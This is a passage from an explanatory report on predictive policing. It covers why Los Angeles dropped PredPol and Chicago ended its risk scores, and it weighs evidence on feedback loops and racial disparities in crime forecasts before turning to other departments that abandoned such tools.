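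The department used PredPol for another year. On 15 October 2019 the commission voted 3–0 for changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will* (2019). The department would write a manual, create a unit to oversee its data programmes, consult community groups before starting new ones and publish regular figures. Officers would also stop using their computers to log time spent in the boxes. That ended the less reliable of the two records, but the department would have to fix the errors in the GPS record before it could measure results. Assistant Chief Robert Arcos expected it to be able to do so in early 2020.

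Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa took no part in the decision. Her non-profit organisation had accepted $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company wanted more business with the department, and she had not disclosed the payment at earlier meetings. She said she had taken the money at Mayor Eric Garcetti's request.

The police cleared the room after protests, and the commissioners voted without the public present. A week later the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2019) demanded that they annul the vote, citing a letter signed by more than 450 academics and students. It also criticized the department for repeating the 7.4 percent claim from the founders' trial, because the study's authors held shares in the company. The criticism was fair, although the coalition was wrong to say that PredPol had published the study, which appeared in a statistics journal. The auditors had also repeated the figure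 without mentioning the shares.

In a memo dated 15 April 2020, Moore ended the use of PredPol immediately. He blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had led the mayor to freeze new contracts, according to BuzzFeed News. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quoted him as calling it "a hard decision" and saying the software would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hamid Khan, the coalition's campaign coordinator, did not believe him and said the community's organising had ended PredPol.

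Both explanations are probably partly right. The software had been free a year earlier, so Moore faced a large new bill when the city had little money, which explains the timing. But a city short of money still pays for things it believes it needs. After two years of hearings, Moore had no measured benefit to weigh against the cost, and a well-organised group of opponents would have fought the contract in public.

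## Why did Chicago drop its list of people at risk of violence?

The Chicago Police Department shut down its risk scores on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant that funded them ended, when it would have had to start paying for them itself. Critics had attacked the scores for five years, and the department had responded by commissioning new versions.

The Strategic Subject List was far bigger than the Los Angeles list of chronic offenders, which held a few hundred names. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology wrote the formulas, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for the work. By July 2018 the department held scores for 399,412 people, equal to about one in seven of the city's population.

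### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

The 2012 version estimated a person's risk of being murdered by counting how many people arrested with him were later murdered, and how many of his fellow arrestees had shared an arrest with a later murder victim. It used links from the past five years and gave more weight to recent ones. For people with many links, the formula gave odds thousands of times those of the general public. The team did not trust numbers that large and capped the scores at "500+".

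Commanders were supposed to receive the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the 22 police districts, plus everyone with the maximum score. But headquarters staff reviewed the names, dropped some and added others. On 26 March 2013 the list held 426 people.

By the last two versions, the institute's team had changed both the question and the data. The model now estimated the chance that someone would be a victim or an offender in a shooting within 18 months. Since police records cannot identify shooters whom nobody catches, "offender" in practice meant a person arrested for a shooting. The Chicago Police Department listed the inputs to the final version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, in order of importance:

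1. Shootings in which the person was the victim
2. Age at the latest arrest, with younger people at higher risk
3. Aggravated batteries or assaults in which the person was the victim
4. Whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling
5. Arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
6. Arrests for violent offences

Two of the list's top three inputs record harm that other people did to the person being scored. The previous version also used drug arrests and gang affiliation.

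Everyone arrested at least once in the previous four years got a score, whether or not the arrest involved violence. Shooting victims with no arrest did not get one because the department had no reliable way to look them up. The police give a permanent record number to each person they arrest and fingerprint, but not to victims. The Chicago Office of Inspector General pointed out that people could enter the database after an arrest for certain kinds of speeding, but not after being shot. Being shot was the strongest warning sign in the model, but the model could not use it for anyone the police had never arrested.

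The database was also far too large to help officers decide whom to worry about. Eddie Johnson, then the police superintendent, said in August 2016 that "1,400 individuals" drove the city's gun violence, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment*. After the Chicago Sun-Times won a legal fight for the data, Upturn (2017) found that 287,404 of the 398,684 people in the database, or 72 percent, scored above 250, the level that the department said brought extra police attention.

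Very few of the people who scored above 250 could have been about to get shot. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) counts 4,244 shooting victims in Chicago over one 18-month period. Even if all of them had scored above 250, they would have made up only 1.5 percent of the people with scores that high.

### RAND's test of the first list

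Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the three RAND researchers who had evaluated Shreveport's forecast maps, also studied the first Chicago list. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), they followed the 426 people on it for a year after March 2013. The department would not choose names at random, so the researchers needed another group to compare with those on the list.

The department chose people for the list inconsistently, so many people with similar scores were left off and could serve as a comparison group. Some districts had few high-risk people and filled their quotas with lower scorers, while headquarters left out some high scorers in other districts. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim, then gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and past contact with the police. The weighted group was statistically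 equivalent to about 273 people. The listed people still had higher average risk scores, 269 against 209, so the researchers adjusted for that as well.

The table gives the odds of each outcome for people on the list, relative to similar people who were not on it. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Relative odds | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
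| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the list made the people on it neither more nor less likely to get shot. But the study's margins of error were so wide that the list could have cut their odds of being shot by more than half, or raised them by three-quarters, without the study detecting it.

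The one clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting, based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The researchers tested five measures, and chance alone would produce at least one difference that strong about one time in 15.

If the difference is real, the list may have provoked violence or it may have helped the police make arrests. The department told the researchers that officers checked the list for possible suspects after a shooting. The researchers thought it more likely that the list had helped with arrests, partly because nobody they interviewed had noticed a surge of shootings by listed people. Arrest records gave a date for only five of the nine shootings, and one of those five happened before the list came out, so the list cannot have provoked it.

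Murders in the city fell by about four a month from April 2013, but the decline was already under way. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in one of the preceding months, they found a fall at least as large.

The list could hardly have changed the city's murder rate in any case. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year, three were on it. If the police had kept all 426 listed people alive, the total would have been 402. The listed people were at high risk by most standards, but more than 99 percent of them were not murdered within the year. The 0.7 percent who were murdered represented about twice the rate for people with links who were not listed.

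The police also did very little with the list. Headquarters gave commanders wide discretion and almost no guidance. The researchers watched 48 presentations at CompStat meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. In ten districts, officers were to approach listed people only if they noticed them. In seven others, officers went looking for them, usually at home. Only one district, with fewer than 5 percent of the names, ran a formal programme of visits with a representative of a non-profit that helped former offenders.

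Officers filled in more contact cards on listed people than on the comparison group, but they never had settled guidance on what to say to someone at high risk of being murdered. Saunders and colleagues questioned whether the pilot was a prevention strategy at all.

### "More than 3 times as accurate"

The Chicago Police Department responded five days after the study appeared. Its news release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), accepted that the visits had shown no effect in their first months but called the findings outdated. RAND had studied version 1 of the list, and the department was using version 5, which it described as "more than 3 times as accurate". Every district now visited people at risk, and commanders had to report on the visits at CompStat.

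The department was right that RAND had not tested the model's accuracy, as RAND's researchers had said. The new version may well have been better. Within a year, 29 of the 426 people on the first version's list, or 6.8 percent, were victims of a shooting or were arrested for one. At a steady rate, that would be about 10 percent over 18 months. The institute later reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on the new version's list were involved in gun violence within 18 months, nearly three times that rate.

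However, that figure came from the people who built the model. The inspector general found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5, although the terms of a grant extension called for an evaluation of version 5. Version 5 was already in use when RAND published its evaluation of version 1, and nobody outside the project checked the versions in between.

An outside check would have been worthwhile because police use of the list could make the model look more accurate without improving its predictions. A prediction counted as correct whenever a listed person was arrested for a shooting. If detectives searched the list for suspects, as the department had told RAND they did, some of those arrests would happen because the person was on it.

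The department's other public claims were harder to believe. Chicago magazine reported that in May 2016 the department said three out of four people shot in the city that year were on the list. According to a RAND commentary reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the list had more than 1,000 names and nobody had independently verified the claim. At the rate Heller and colleagues counted, about 940 people would be shot in Chicago in four months, and three-quarters of that is about 700. For the claim to be true, roughly half or more of the people on the list would have had to be shot between January and April.

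The claim makes more sense if the department was counting everyone with a score, but then it is weak evidence that the formula worked. In the year RAND studied, 79 percent of murder victims had a criminal history, so a list of everyone the police had arrested would have included about as many victims.

### Can anyone predict who will get shot?

Independent researchers later showed that police records can identify people at very high risk of being shot. Heller and colleagues trained a model on 20 years of Chicago police records and tested it on a later period. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, almost 17 percent were shot within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the whole city. The model used over 1,400 pieces of information per person, but among the 4,244 people ranked highest, it found only about 10 percent more victims than an ordinary linear formula.

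They chose to predict only victims. Many shootings in Chicago never lead to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests partly learns whom the police tend to arrest, and nobody can check how well it identifies the people who fire the guns. Hospital and police records of who got shot have much less of this problem. The Strategic Subject List used a single score to cover both victims and arrestees.

Heller and colleagues thought their predictions could guide social services and warned against using them to direct law enforcement. They estimated that a service that halved the risk for the 500 people with the highest predicted risk would pay for itself at up to $190,900 a person, because shootings are so costly. They did not show that such a service exists. Like the police model, theirs cannot score people who have had no recent contact with the police.

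So the idea behind the list was sound enough. RAND last reviewed the list in 2019, in its final version. According to the Associated Press' *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the researchers lacked detailed information about the formula but thought it might be able to identify people at higher risk of becoming victims. They objected that the scores went out of date quickly and took a long time to update.

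John Hollywood, who worked on RAND's Chicago evaluations, called the models "operationally unsuitable" in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, his slides for the 2024 National Academies workshop. He argued that people are at high risk of getting shot for widely different reasons, and that a score does not tell an officer which reason applies. A man whose friends are in a feud needs different help from one who owes money for drugs. The department also never settled what officers should do with the final version of the list. It stopped work on the list and asked RAND to evaluate its real-time crime centres instead, the district control rooms where staff watch cameras and gunshot sensors. RAND published that evaluation, *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Agniel, Woods and colleagues, 2019), a month after the department dropped the scores.

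### Two and a half years without an update

Joseph Ferguson, the city's inspector general, published his advisory on 23 January 2020. The programme had already closed, so his staff wrote the advisory mainly for other departments that might consider building a similar one.

They found that the department had not updated the scores between August 2016, the month it dismissed RAND's study as outdated, and January 2019. Each score was a forecast for the following 18 months, so the period covered by the August 2016 scores ended in about February 2018. Officers were looking at expired forecasts for the next 11 months. People first arrested after August 2016 had no score, and someone shot in 2017 kept his earlier score.

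The underlying records also had errors. Some people had no age at latest arrest, although age was one of the strongest inputs. Others had crimes recorded after the date of their death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small share of people, and the stale scores were a much larger problem.

Few officers knew what the scores meant. The only training material for commanders described version 3, which still counted arrests shared with other people involved in violence, and two commanders knew of no formal training. The department had confirmed 64,947 of the people with a score, or 16.3 percent, as gang members. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were.

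That mistake could have done damage, because any sworn officer could look up anyone's score. From March 2015, officers also began writing scores into the narrative part of arrest reports. An officer who shared the commander's belief would have taken a score on a report as a sign of gang membership, although five out of six people with scores were not confirmed members.

The department also shared scores outside its own ranks, although senior staff told the inspector general that no other agency had access to them. It signed an agreement in July 2015 to share them with the Cook County Sheriff's Office, and it sometimes sent county prosecutors records that included defendants' scores. Its email briefings to the mayor's office on the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether a victim or an offender had a score. None of the outside staff whom the inspector general's office interviewed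 had received guidelines on using the scores.

### A forecast of victims in the hands of prosecutors

The department used one score for two different purposes. Under its Custom Notification programme, police officers, community members and social workers visited people at risk to warn them and offer help. Under another programme, the police worked with prosecutors to "detain, convict, and incarcerate" repeat offenders, and commanders could use a high score as one of ten criteria for choosing them.

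The Chicago Police Department said on its website that the final model entered into enforcement decisions "under no circumstance", but the department had not rewritten its orders to match. In August 2019, seven months after the final model had replaced the Strategic Subject List, the order for the prosecution programme still referred to the list. Several senior officers told the inspector general that the scores were only for the visits, so some of them did not know what the department's own orders allowed.

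Even the visits could harm the people who received them. Under the department's rules, someone who had received a notification might face harsher charges if the police arrested him again. A man could get a high score largely because he had been shot and had been arrested without being charged, receive a visit meant to help him, and then face a heavier charge at his next arrest.

The model treated every arrest as if the person had committed the crime. The inspector general's office recommended that future models distinguish arrests that led to a conviction from those that did not. An arrest alone may well predict violence, though the office took no view on this. Police can arrest the wrong man for a robbery because he spends time with robbers, and that company also puts him in danger. Counting the arrest does him little harm if his score only leads to an offer of a job or a place to live.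 But if the score can affect a criminal charge, the arrest counts against him even though no court has found him guilty.

There is some evidence that the list led to weaker cases in court. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a Duke University undergraduate thesis, compared people eligible for the pilot list with similar people who narrowly missed eligibility. Eligible people were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, and people with earlier drug arrests accounted for most of the difference. One explanation is that police relied on weaker evidence when arresting people they already suspected. This is a single student's estimate, and RAND had found no significant increase in arrests overall, so the finding needs further study.

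### The grant runs out

The department launched the final model on 9 January 2019. The federal funding, already extended by a year, and the partnership with the institute were both due to end that September. The inspector general found that in January the department still had no plan for running the model after September. In August the department told his office that it would close the programme.

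As of August, the department did not have the algorithm. The institute's team had always calculated the scores itself, using data with the names removed, and sent them back for the police to match to people. Without the algorithm, the department could not produce new scores once the partnership ended. On 21 November, three weeks after the shutdown, it told the inspector general that it expected to receive the algorithm the following week.

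The department's spokesman, Luis Agostini, gave a different explanation, telling the Associated Press that it had decided to end the programme after RAND's 2019 review. This may also be true, since the review found that the scores were slow to update, which was a reason to stop paying for them. But the department had already failed to plan for the end of the grant before the review could have given it a reason to stop.

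The department kept the programme through years of loud criticism. In 2014 The Verge, a technology site, compared the list to *Minority Report*, the film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. RAND published its study in 2016, and the Sun-Times released the data in 2017. If criticism had been the main cause, the department should have ended the programme after one of those events, or at least not introduced a new version in 2019.

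The cost of keeping the list would have been modest. The $3.8 million in grants dated from 2009 to 2015 and lasted until 2019, which is less than $400,000 a year. The police department would presumably have found that much if it had believed the scores were preventing shootings. But after seven years with the list, it still did not know whether the list had prevented any, and it was already putting money into the crime centres.

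Criticism probably made it easier to end the programme. Hollywood thinks much of the public fear arose because people mistook a forecast of victims for a "bad guy list". He suspects that so few departments have tried to score individuals partly because of the ethical and reputational risk of appearing to punish people for things they have not done. A commander who asked for money to continue would have had to defend that risk without any results to show. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, cited years of criticism and a study showing the lists were ineffective, and argued that the department should never have used them.

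The inspector general addressed the advisory to Chicago's interim police superintendent, Charlie Beck, a former Los Angeles chief. The visits to people at risk continued. Officers still chose whom to visit, using gang audits, reports from informants and officers, and their knowledge of local conflicts. The inspector general recommended, among other things, that the department find out whether those methods could accurately predict who was at risk.

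## Did the forecasts concentrate police in Black and Latino neighbourhoods?

Critics of predictive policing software most often objected that it would keep sending officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. PredPol replied that its formula contained no information about race. But a program that uses only the locations of past crimes can still single out neighbourhoods where mostly Black or Latino people live. Adam Schuessler, the deputy police chief in Elgin, Illinois, whose department had been a PredPol customer, called this "bias-by-proxy" in an interview with The Markup.

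The objection combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Police records show where officers have worked as well as where crime happens.
2. The forecasts fall mostly on poor, Black and Latino areas.
3. Officers police those areas differently because of the forecasts.

There is strong evidence that police records reflect past policing, at least for drug crime. In most of the cities studied, the forecasts were also more concentrated in Black, Latino and poor areas. Much less is known about how officers responded, mainly because departments seldom released patrol records.

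### What police records measure

Drug crime is the clearest case, because the people involved rarely call the police. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug arrests in Oakland in 2010 with an estimate of where the city's drug users lived. They based the estimate on a national survey of drug use and a simulated population with the same make-up as the city's. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even.

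Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011. The formula would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

Lum noted in HRDAG's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. If buyers travel to a few street markets, drug crime may be more concentrated than drug use, which would explain some of the gap in arrests. PredPol told customers not to forecast drug crime, but four of the departments that The Markup later studied did so. One was Piscataway, New Jersey, where the software made nearly 9,600 drug forecasts and the police chief did not recall any such advice.

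Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, looked at a wider range of police records. They found 13 places that had developed or used forecasting tools while a government investigation or court settlement was documenting corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the years of misconduct were available to the software.

The researchers compared dates and public documents. They did not have the data that went into the software, and the availability of police records does not prove that the software used them. Their evidence is strongest for Chicago, whose risk scores used arrests directly. Federal investigators had found that some Chicago officers wrote false reports, which in some cases led to false arrests and convictions. In New Orleans, the Justice Department had documented unlawful stops and searches, and Palantir's system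 drew on officers' field interview cards. The evidence is weakest for Maricopa County, Arizona, where a court had found that the sheriff's office stopped Latino drivers unconstitutionally. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that the office used forecasting itself, and could not confirm that its records had reached the software that nearby cities used.

PredPol defended its forecasts by saying they relied on victims' reports. But officers decide how to classify what a victim tells them. Richardson and colleagues reported that the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, but found no evidence on whether the errors had reached PredPol. Departments' data feeds also included crimes that officers reported themselves.

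### How a feedback loop works

Skewed crime records can become more skewed when a department uses them to direct patrols. Lum and Isaac tested this by assuming that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them. When they fed the extra crimes back into the formula, the gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted places kept widening.

Ensign and colleagues explained why with a model in which red and black balls in an urn stand for the crimes on record in two districts. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

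If the two districts have equal crime, the department never learns this, because the mix of balls settles at a level that depends on the starting mix and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If one district has even slightly more crime, almost all the balls eventually become its colour. Ensign and colleagues proved that if officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, they will end up going only to the second.

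As a simplified example, suppose those are the rates in a city's north and south districts. The police department makes 1,000 visits a year and divides them in proportion to the crimes officers found in each district the year before.

| Year | Visits to the north | Visits to the south | Crimes found in the north | Crimes found in the south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
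| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |

Ensign and colleagues thought each district should get police in proportion to its crime. The south has 11 crimes for every 10 in the north, so it should get 52.4 percent of the visits, and in year 2 it does. After that, officers find more crime in the south partly because they go there more often, and the department treats the extra crimes they find as a sign that more crime happens there.

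The loop is slow when crime rates are this close. The south does not get 92 percent of the visits until year 26. If the department used all its past records instead of one year's, the south would not get two-thirds of the visits until the north's records had grown about a thousandfold. The proof applies to the very long run, and a department may change its software, its chief or its tactics long before then.

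As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find from the data, with a larger share discarded in the district they visit more. The department would keep each crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of visits. In year 2 it would keep 52.4 percent of the crimes found in the north and 47.6 percent of those found in the south, leaving about 24.9 and 27.4. That is the true ratio of 10 to 11, so the split would stay correct.

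Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because they reach the police wherever officers happen to be. Suppose that residents report crime accurately and that their reports get a weight of w in the records, with the rest going to crimes that officers find. If n and s are the crime rates in the north and south, the north's long-run share of visits, x, solves this equation:

**(1 − w)(s − n)x² − [(1 − w)(s − n) + w(n + s)]x + wn = 0**

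With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the south's share comes out like this:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of visits to the south |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| All | 52% (the correct share) |

This is a good argument for PredPol. Victims report most of the burglaries and car thefts that police know about, so forecasts of those crimes should produce only a mild loop of this kind, while forecasts of drug crime could produce a severe one.

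When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's formula with the Oakland drug estimates, the results varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right split. Adding reported crimes did not fully fix this, but their correction brought the average close to the right split. They warn that the correction may fail if residents of some areas report a smaller share of crimes than residents of others, which is probably true of most cities.

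### The Markup's 5.9 million forecasts

None of these studies used forecasts that a police department had received. In 2021, The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed forecasts that departments had received. A link on the Los Angeles police website had led to an unsecured server holding PredPol's reports for dozens of customers. The reporters included only US police departments and sheriffs' offices with at least six months of reports, and excluded forecasts from outside the dates when each agency used the software. That left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 agencies, from February 2018 to January 2021.

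They matched every forecast to a census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents, and ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of forecasts. Then they compared the top 5 percent and the bottom 5 percent with the jurisdiction as a whole.

| Group | Jurisdictions where the group's share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
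|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 | not given |

The Markup found that the most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents in 84 percent of jurisdictions. Even if forecasts had nothing to do with race, each group would be over-represented in up to about half of the jurisdictions, and at least one of the two in perhaps three-quarters, so the figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The figures for white residents are better evidence, since the most-targeted areas had a higher share of them in only 8 of 38 jurisdictions, which is much too far below half to be luck.

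The typical disparity was moderate, but it was much larger in some places. On average, the Black share of the population was 28 percent higher in the most-targeted areas than in the whole jurisdiction, and the Latino share was 16 percent higher. The median correlation between an area's forecasts and its Black share was only 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. In Elgin, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for the block group around a low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

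Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered shopping centre car parks in richer, whiter areas. The reporters matched each box to the residents of its block group, which is a crude unit when the box covers a car park. They also looked at single blocks in the 135 block groups whose population had changed little since 2010. The most-targeted block usually had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block around it.

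PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous, but the company agreed that the reports appeared to come from its software. For example, he said police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts, which multiplied their forecasts. He also argued that if some areas got more boxes, it was because people there reported more crime.

He may be largely right, but reports are an uneven measure of crime. The Markup cites federal surveys in which white victims of violent crime were less likely to report it to the police than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. A 12 percent gap could not by itself give one part of Elgin 19 times as many forecasts as another. Still, the software marked only the top-ranked boxes, so a small difference in reporting could decide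 which of two similar streets got a box every day. Richardson and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction, because people who distrust the police are less likely to report crimes they witness.

The analysis shows where the forecast boxes were, but it cannot show how much of the disparity came from real differences in crime, because there is no complete count of crime to compare the forecasts with.

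### What the founders found in Indianapolis

PredPol's founders had measured a similar disparity three years earlier. In the 2018 paper *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, George Mohler, Raje and colleagues fitted an aftershock model to a year of Indianapolis crime records, then marked the 50 riskiest cells for each day of the following year. Mohler and his co-author Brantingham disclosed in the paper that they sat on PredPol's board.

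If every marked cell got the same amount of patrol, Hispanic residents would get two to four times as much per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. These patrols were hypothetical, and the model used census counts of each racial group to estimate the background rate of crime. PredPol's product did not use those counts, so the disparities it produced may have been different.

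Mohler and colleagues then built a fairer version. An ordinary model chooses the settings that best fit past crimes, which means making a quantity called the log-likelihood, L, as large as possible. They maximised this instead:

**L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²**

Here pₘ is the daily amount of patrol per resident of group m, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. F is zero when all groups get equal patrol, and χ (chi) sets how heavily the model penalises inequality. With a large χ, the groups got nearly equal patrol, except that Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35 percent more for assault and burglary.

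Making the model fair in this sense reduced its accuracy. The ordinary model scored 30 to 250 percent higher on the predictive accuracy index. The researchers suggested that the fairer model might still beat human analysts, who had scored below 3 in the Los Angeles trial, but scores on that index aren't comparable between cities.

The company did not change its product. MacDonald told The Markup that doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The paper itself makes the case for this view. Equal patrol corrects the error if biased arrests have inflated a neighbourhood's crime figures, but if residents really suffer more crime, it takes officers away from the people who most need them. Poor Black and Hispanic areas have often had too few police when residents called for help.

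For burglary, robbery and car theft, which victims usually report, the company's position is reasonable. But Mohler and colleagues wrote that the right choice depends on the city and its data, and the company made one choice for every customer. It did not send customers the paper, which MacDonald described as an academic study independent of PredPol, so police chiefs who had not otherwise heard of the disparity could not decide whether to accept it.

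Robert Cheetham, who ran the company that made HunchLab, told The Markup that the software spread out the areas it marked for patrol so that police would not concentrate in one neighbourhood, and that it did not forecast drug crime or prostitution. The Markup could not determine whether these choices had made patrols any fairer.

### Did officers act differently?

A forecast affects residents only if officers respond to it. The Markup sent more than 100 records requests to 43 agencies, and only two released any data on visits to the forecast boxes. Portage, Michigan, supplied two days' worth, and Plainfield recorded visits to less than 2 percent of its forecasts. The auditors had found that most visits in Los Angeles lasted less than a minute.

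In the eleven departments that released arrest records, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction. But arrests there were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one, which suggests the software mostly marked places where police were already making arrests. This comparison is only weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect, because nobody knows on which days officers followed them.

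One arrest in Elgin shows how hard it is to trace a forecast's effect. Police arrested a man for trespassing and weapons possession at the heavily targeted housing complex while a PredPol forecast was in effect. His girlfriend, a tenant, said the arrest led to an eviction notice for her and their children. Schuessler said the forecast had not prompted the arrest and officers were often at the complex because of other police programmes.

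PredPol's founders ran a field trial in Los Angeles that randomly determined each day whether officers got the software's map or an analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined the trial's arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Black and Latino people made up 86.2 percent of the arrests they counted on the analysts' days and 86.6 percent on the software's days, a difference well within the range of chance. Total arrests in the trial's three divisions did not change significantly either.

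Inside the boxes, the picture was different:

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analysts' map | Software's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled, and 145 of the 157 additional arrests were of Black or Latino people. The Black and Latino share of arrests hardly changed because it was already high. Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to the software's greater accuracy, since its boxes contained more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both maps in two divisions and lower on the software's map in the third.

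That explanation is plausible, but dividing by recorded crime could hide the effect critics feared. If officers recorded more crimes because they were in the box, both numbers would rise. A cleaner test would count arrests in the software's boxes on days when officers carried the analysts' map. The trial produced both maps every day, but the paper does not report that count.

The study found that the software's map did not make arrests in these divisions more racially skewed than the analysts' map did. Both maps could still have been unfair, because the analysts worked from the same police records as the software. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether the arrests themselves were biased and had no data on stops and searches. Arrests make up only about 1.6 percent of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public.

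In *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), the economist Ranae Jabri studied a large US jurisdiction, which she agreed not to name, that changed its PredPol settings on 20 November 2019 to include burglaries. The software kept calculating boxes under the old settings, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received with similar boxes that they never saw.

Sending officers a forecast box reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and one district would receive that many boxes in roughly six weeks of day shifts. It also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence, mainly because arrests of white people fell. In traffic cases, where officers have more discretion, there were signs that arrests of Black people rose.

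This is the best evidence that the boxes changed what happened on the street, but it comes from a working paper that covers one jurisdiction and infers police presence from the delivery of a box. It is also compatible with the Los Angeles result, because marking a box may widen racial gaps in arrests whether a program or an analyst chooses it, and a trial that compares the program's boxes with the analyst's would not detect that.

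Jabri found that serious crime fell in the boxes, while recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. Patrolling the boxes would therefore tend to lower their ranking in later forecasts of serious crime alone, but raise it in forecasts of traffic offences, which could create a feedback loop.

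## Why did other departments give it up?

Los Angeles and Chicago ended their programmes after years of hearings, audits and newspaper stories. Most other departments let a subscription lapse, and several had done so before 2019, when the press began to describe a retreat. These are the best-documented cases, in order of departure, with Pasco County's lawsuit last:

| Place | Product | Years | Cost | Reason given | Evidence the police had |
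|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milpitas, California | PredPol | 2013–2014 | $12,500, from a state grant | Minimal benefit, too few officers | Comparison with its own crime tracking |
| Palo Alto, California | PredPol | 2013–2015 | $20,000, from a state grant | No value | Its own trial |
| Burbank, California | Box forecasts | 2014–2016, then optional | $15,000 a year | Officers' complaints | Union survey |
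| Baden-Württemberg, Germany | PRECOBS | 2015–2016, tested again 2017–2018 | — | Licence expired, unclear results | Independent evaluation |
| Santa Cruz, California | PredPol | 2011–2017, banned 2020 | — | Conflict with residents | New chief's judgement |
| Kent, England | PredPol | 2012–2018 | £100,000 a year | Could not show less crime | Accuracy test, internal review |
| Mountain View, California | PredPol | 2013–2018 | Over $60,000 in total | Mixed results | Its own use |
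| Elgin, Illinois | PredPol | 2018–2020 | — | Bias, according to a later interview | Officers' doubts |
| Basel-Landschaft, Switzerland | PRECOBS | Until 2020 | — | Analysts needed more | — |
| Pasco County, Florida | In-house list of people | From 2011 | — | Sued in 2021, settled in 2024 | — |

### Small cities that left quietly

Milpitas signed a three-year, $37,000 contract in 2013 and gave up the software after about a year. Three years later its police chief, Steve Pangelinan, said that the "minimal benefit did not justify continuing costs", according to Government Technology's *Milpitas, Calif., Police Department Nixes Predictive Policing Contract*. He often had too few officers to cover the places the software marked and still answer urgent calls. He also thought the department's own way of tracking crime was often more accurate.

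Departments had bought forecasts because they were short of officers, but Milpitas had too few to use them. A forecast only helps if officers have time between calls to act on it.

Serious crime in the city rose by 2 percent in 2013 and 4 percent in 2014, then fell by more than 8 percent in 2015 and by another 13 percent in early 2016. PredPol's advertisements compared crime before and after departments adopted the software. The same kind of comparison here would suggest that cancelling it reduced crime. Pangelinan would not say why crime was falling.

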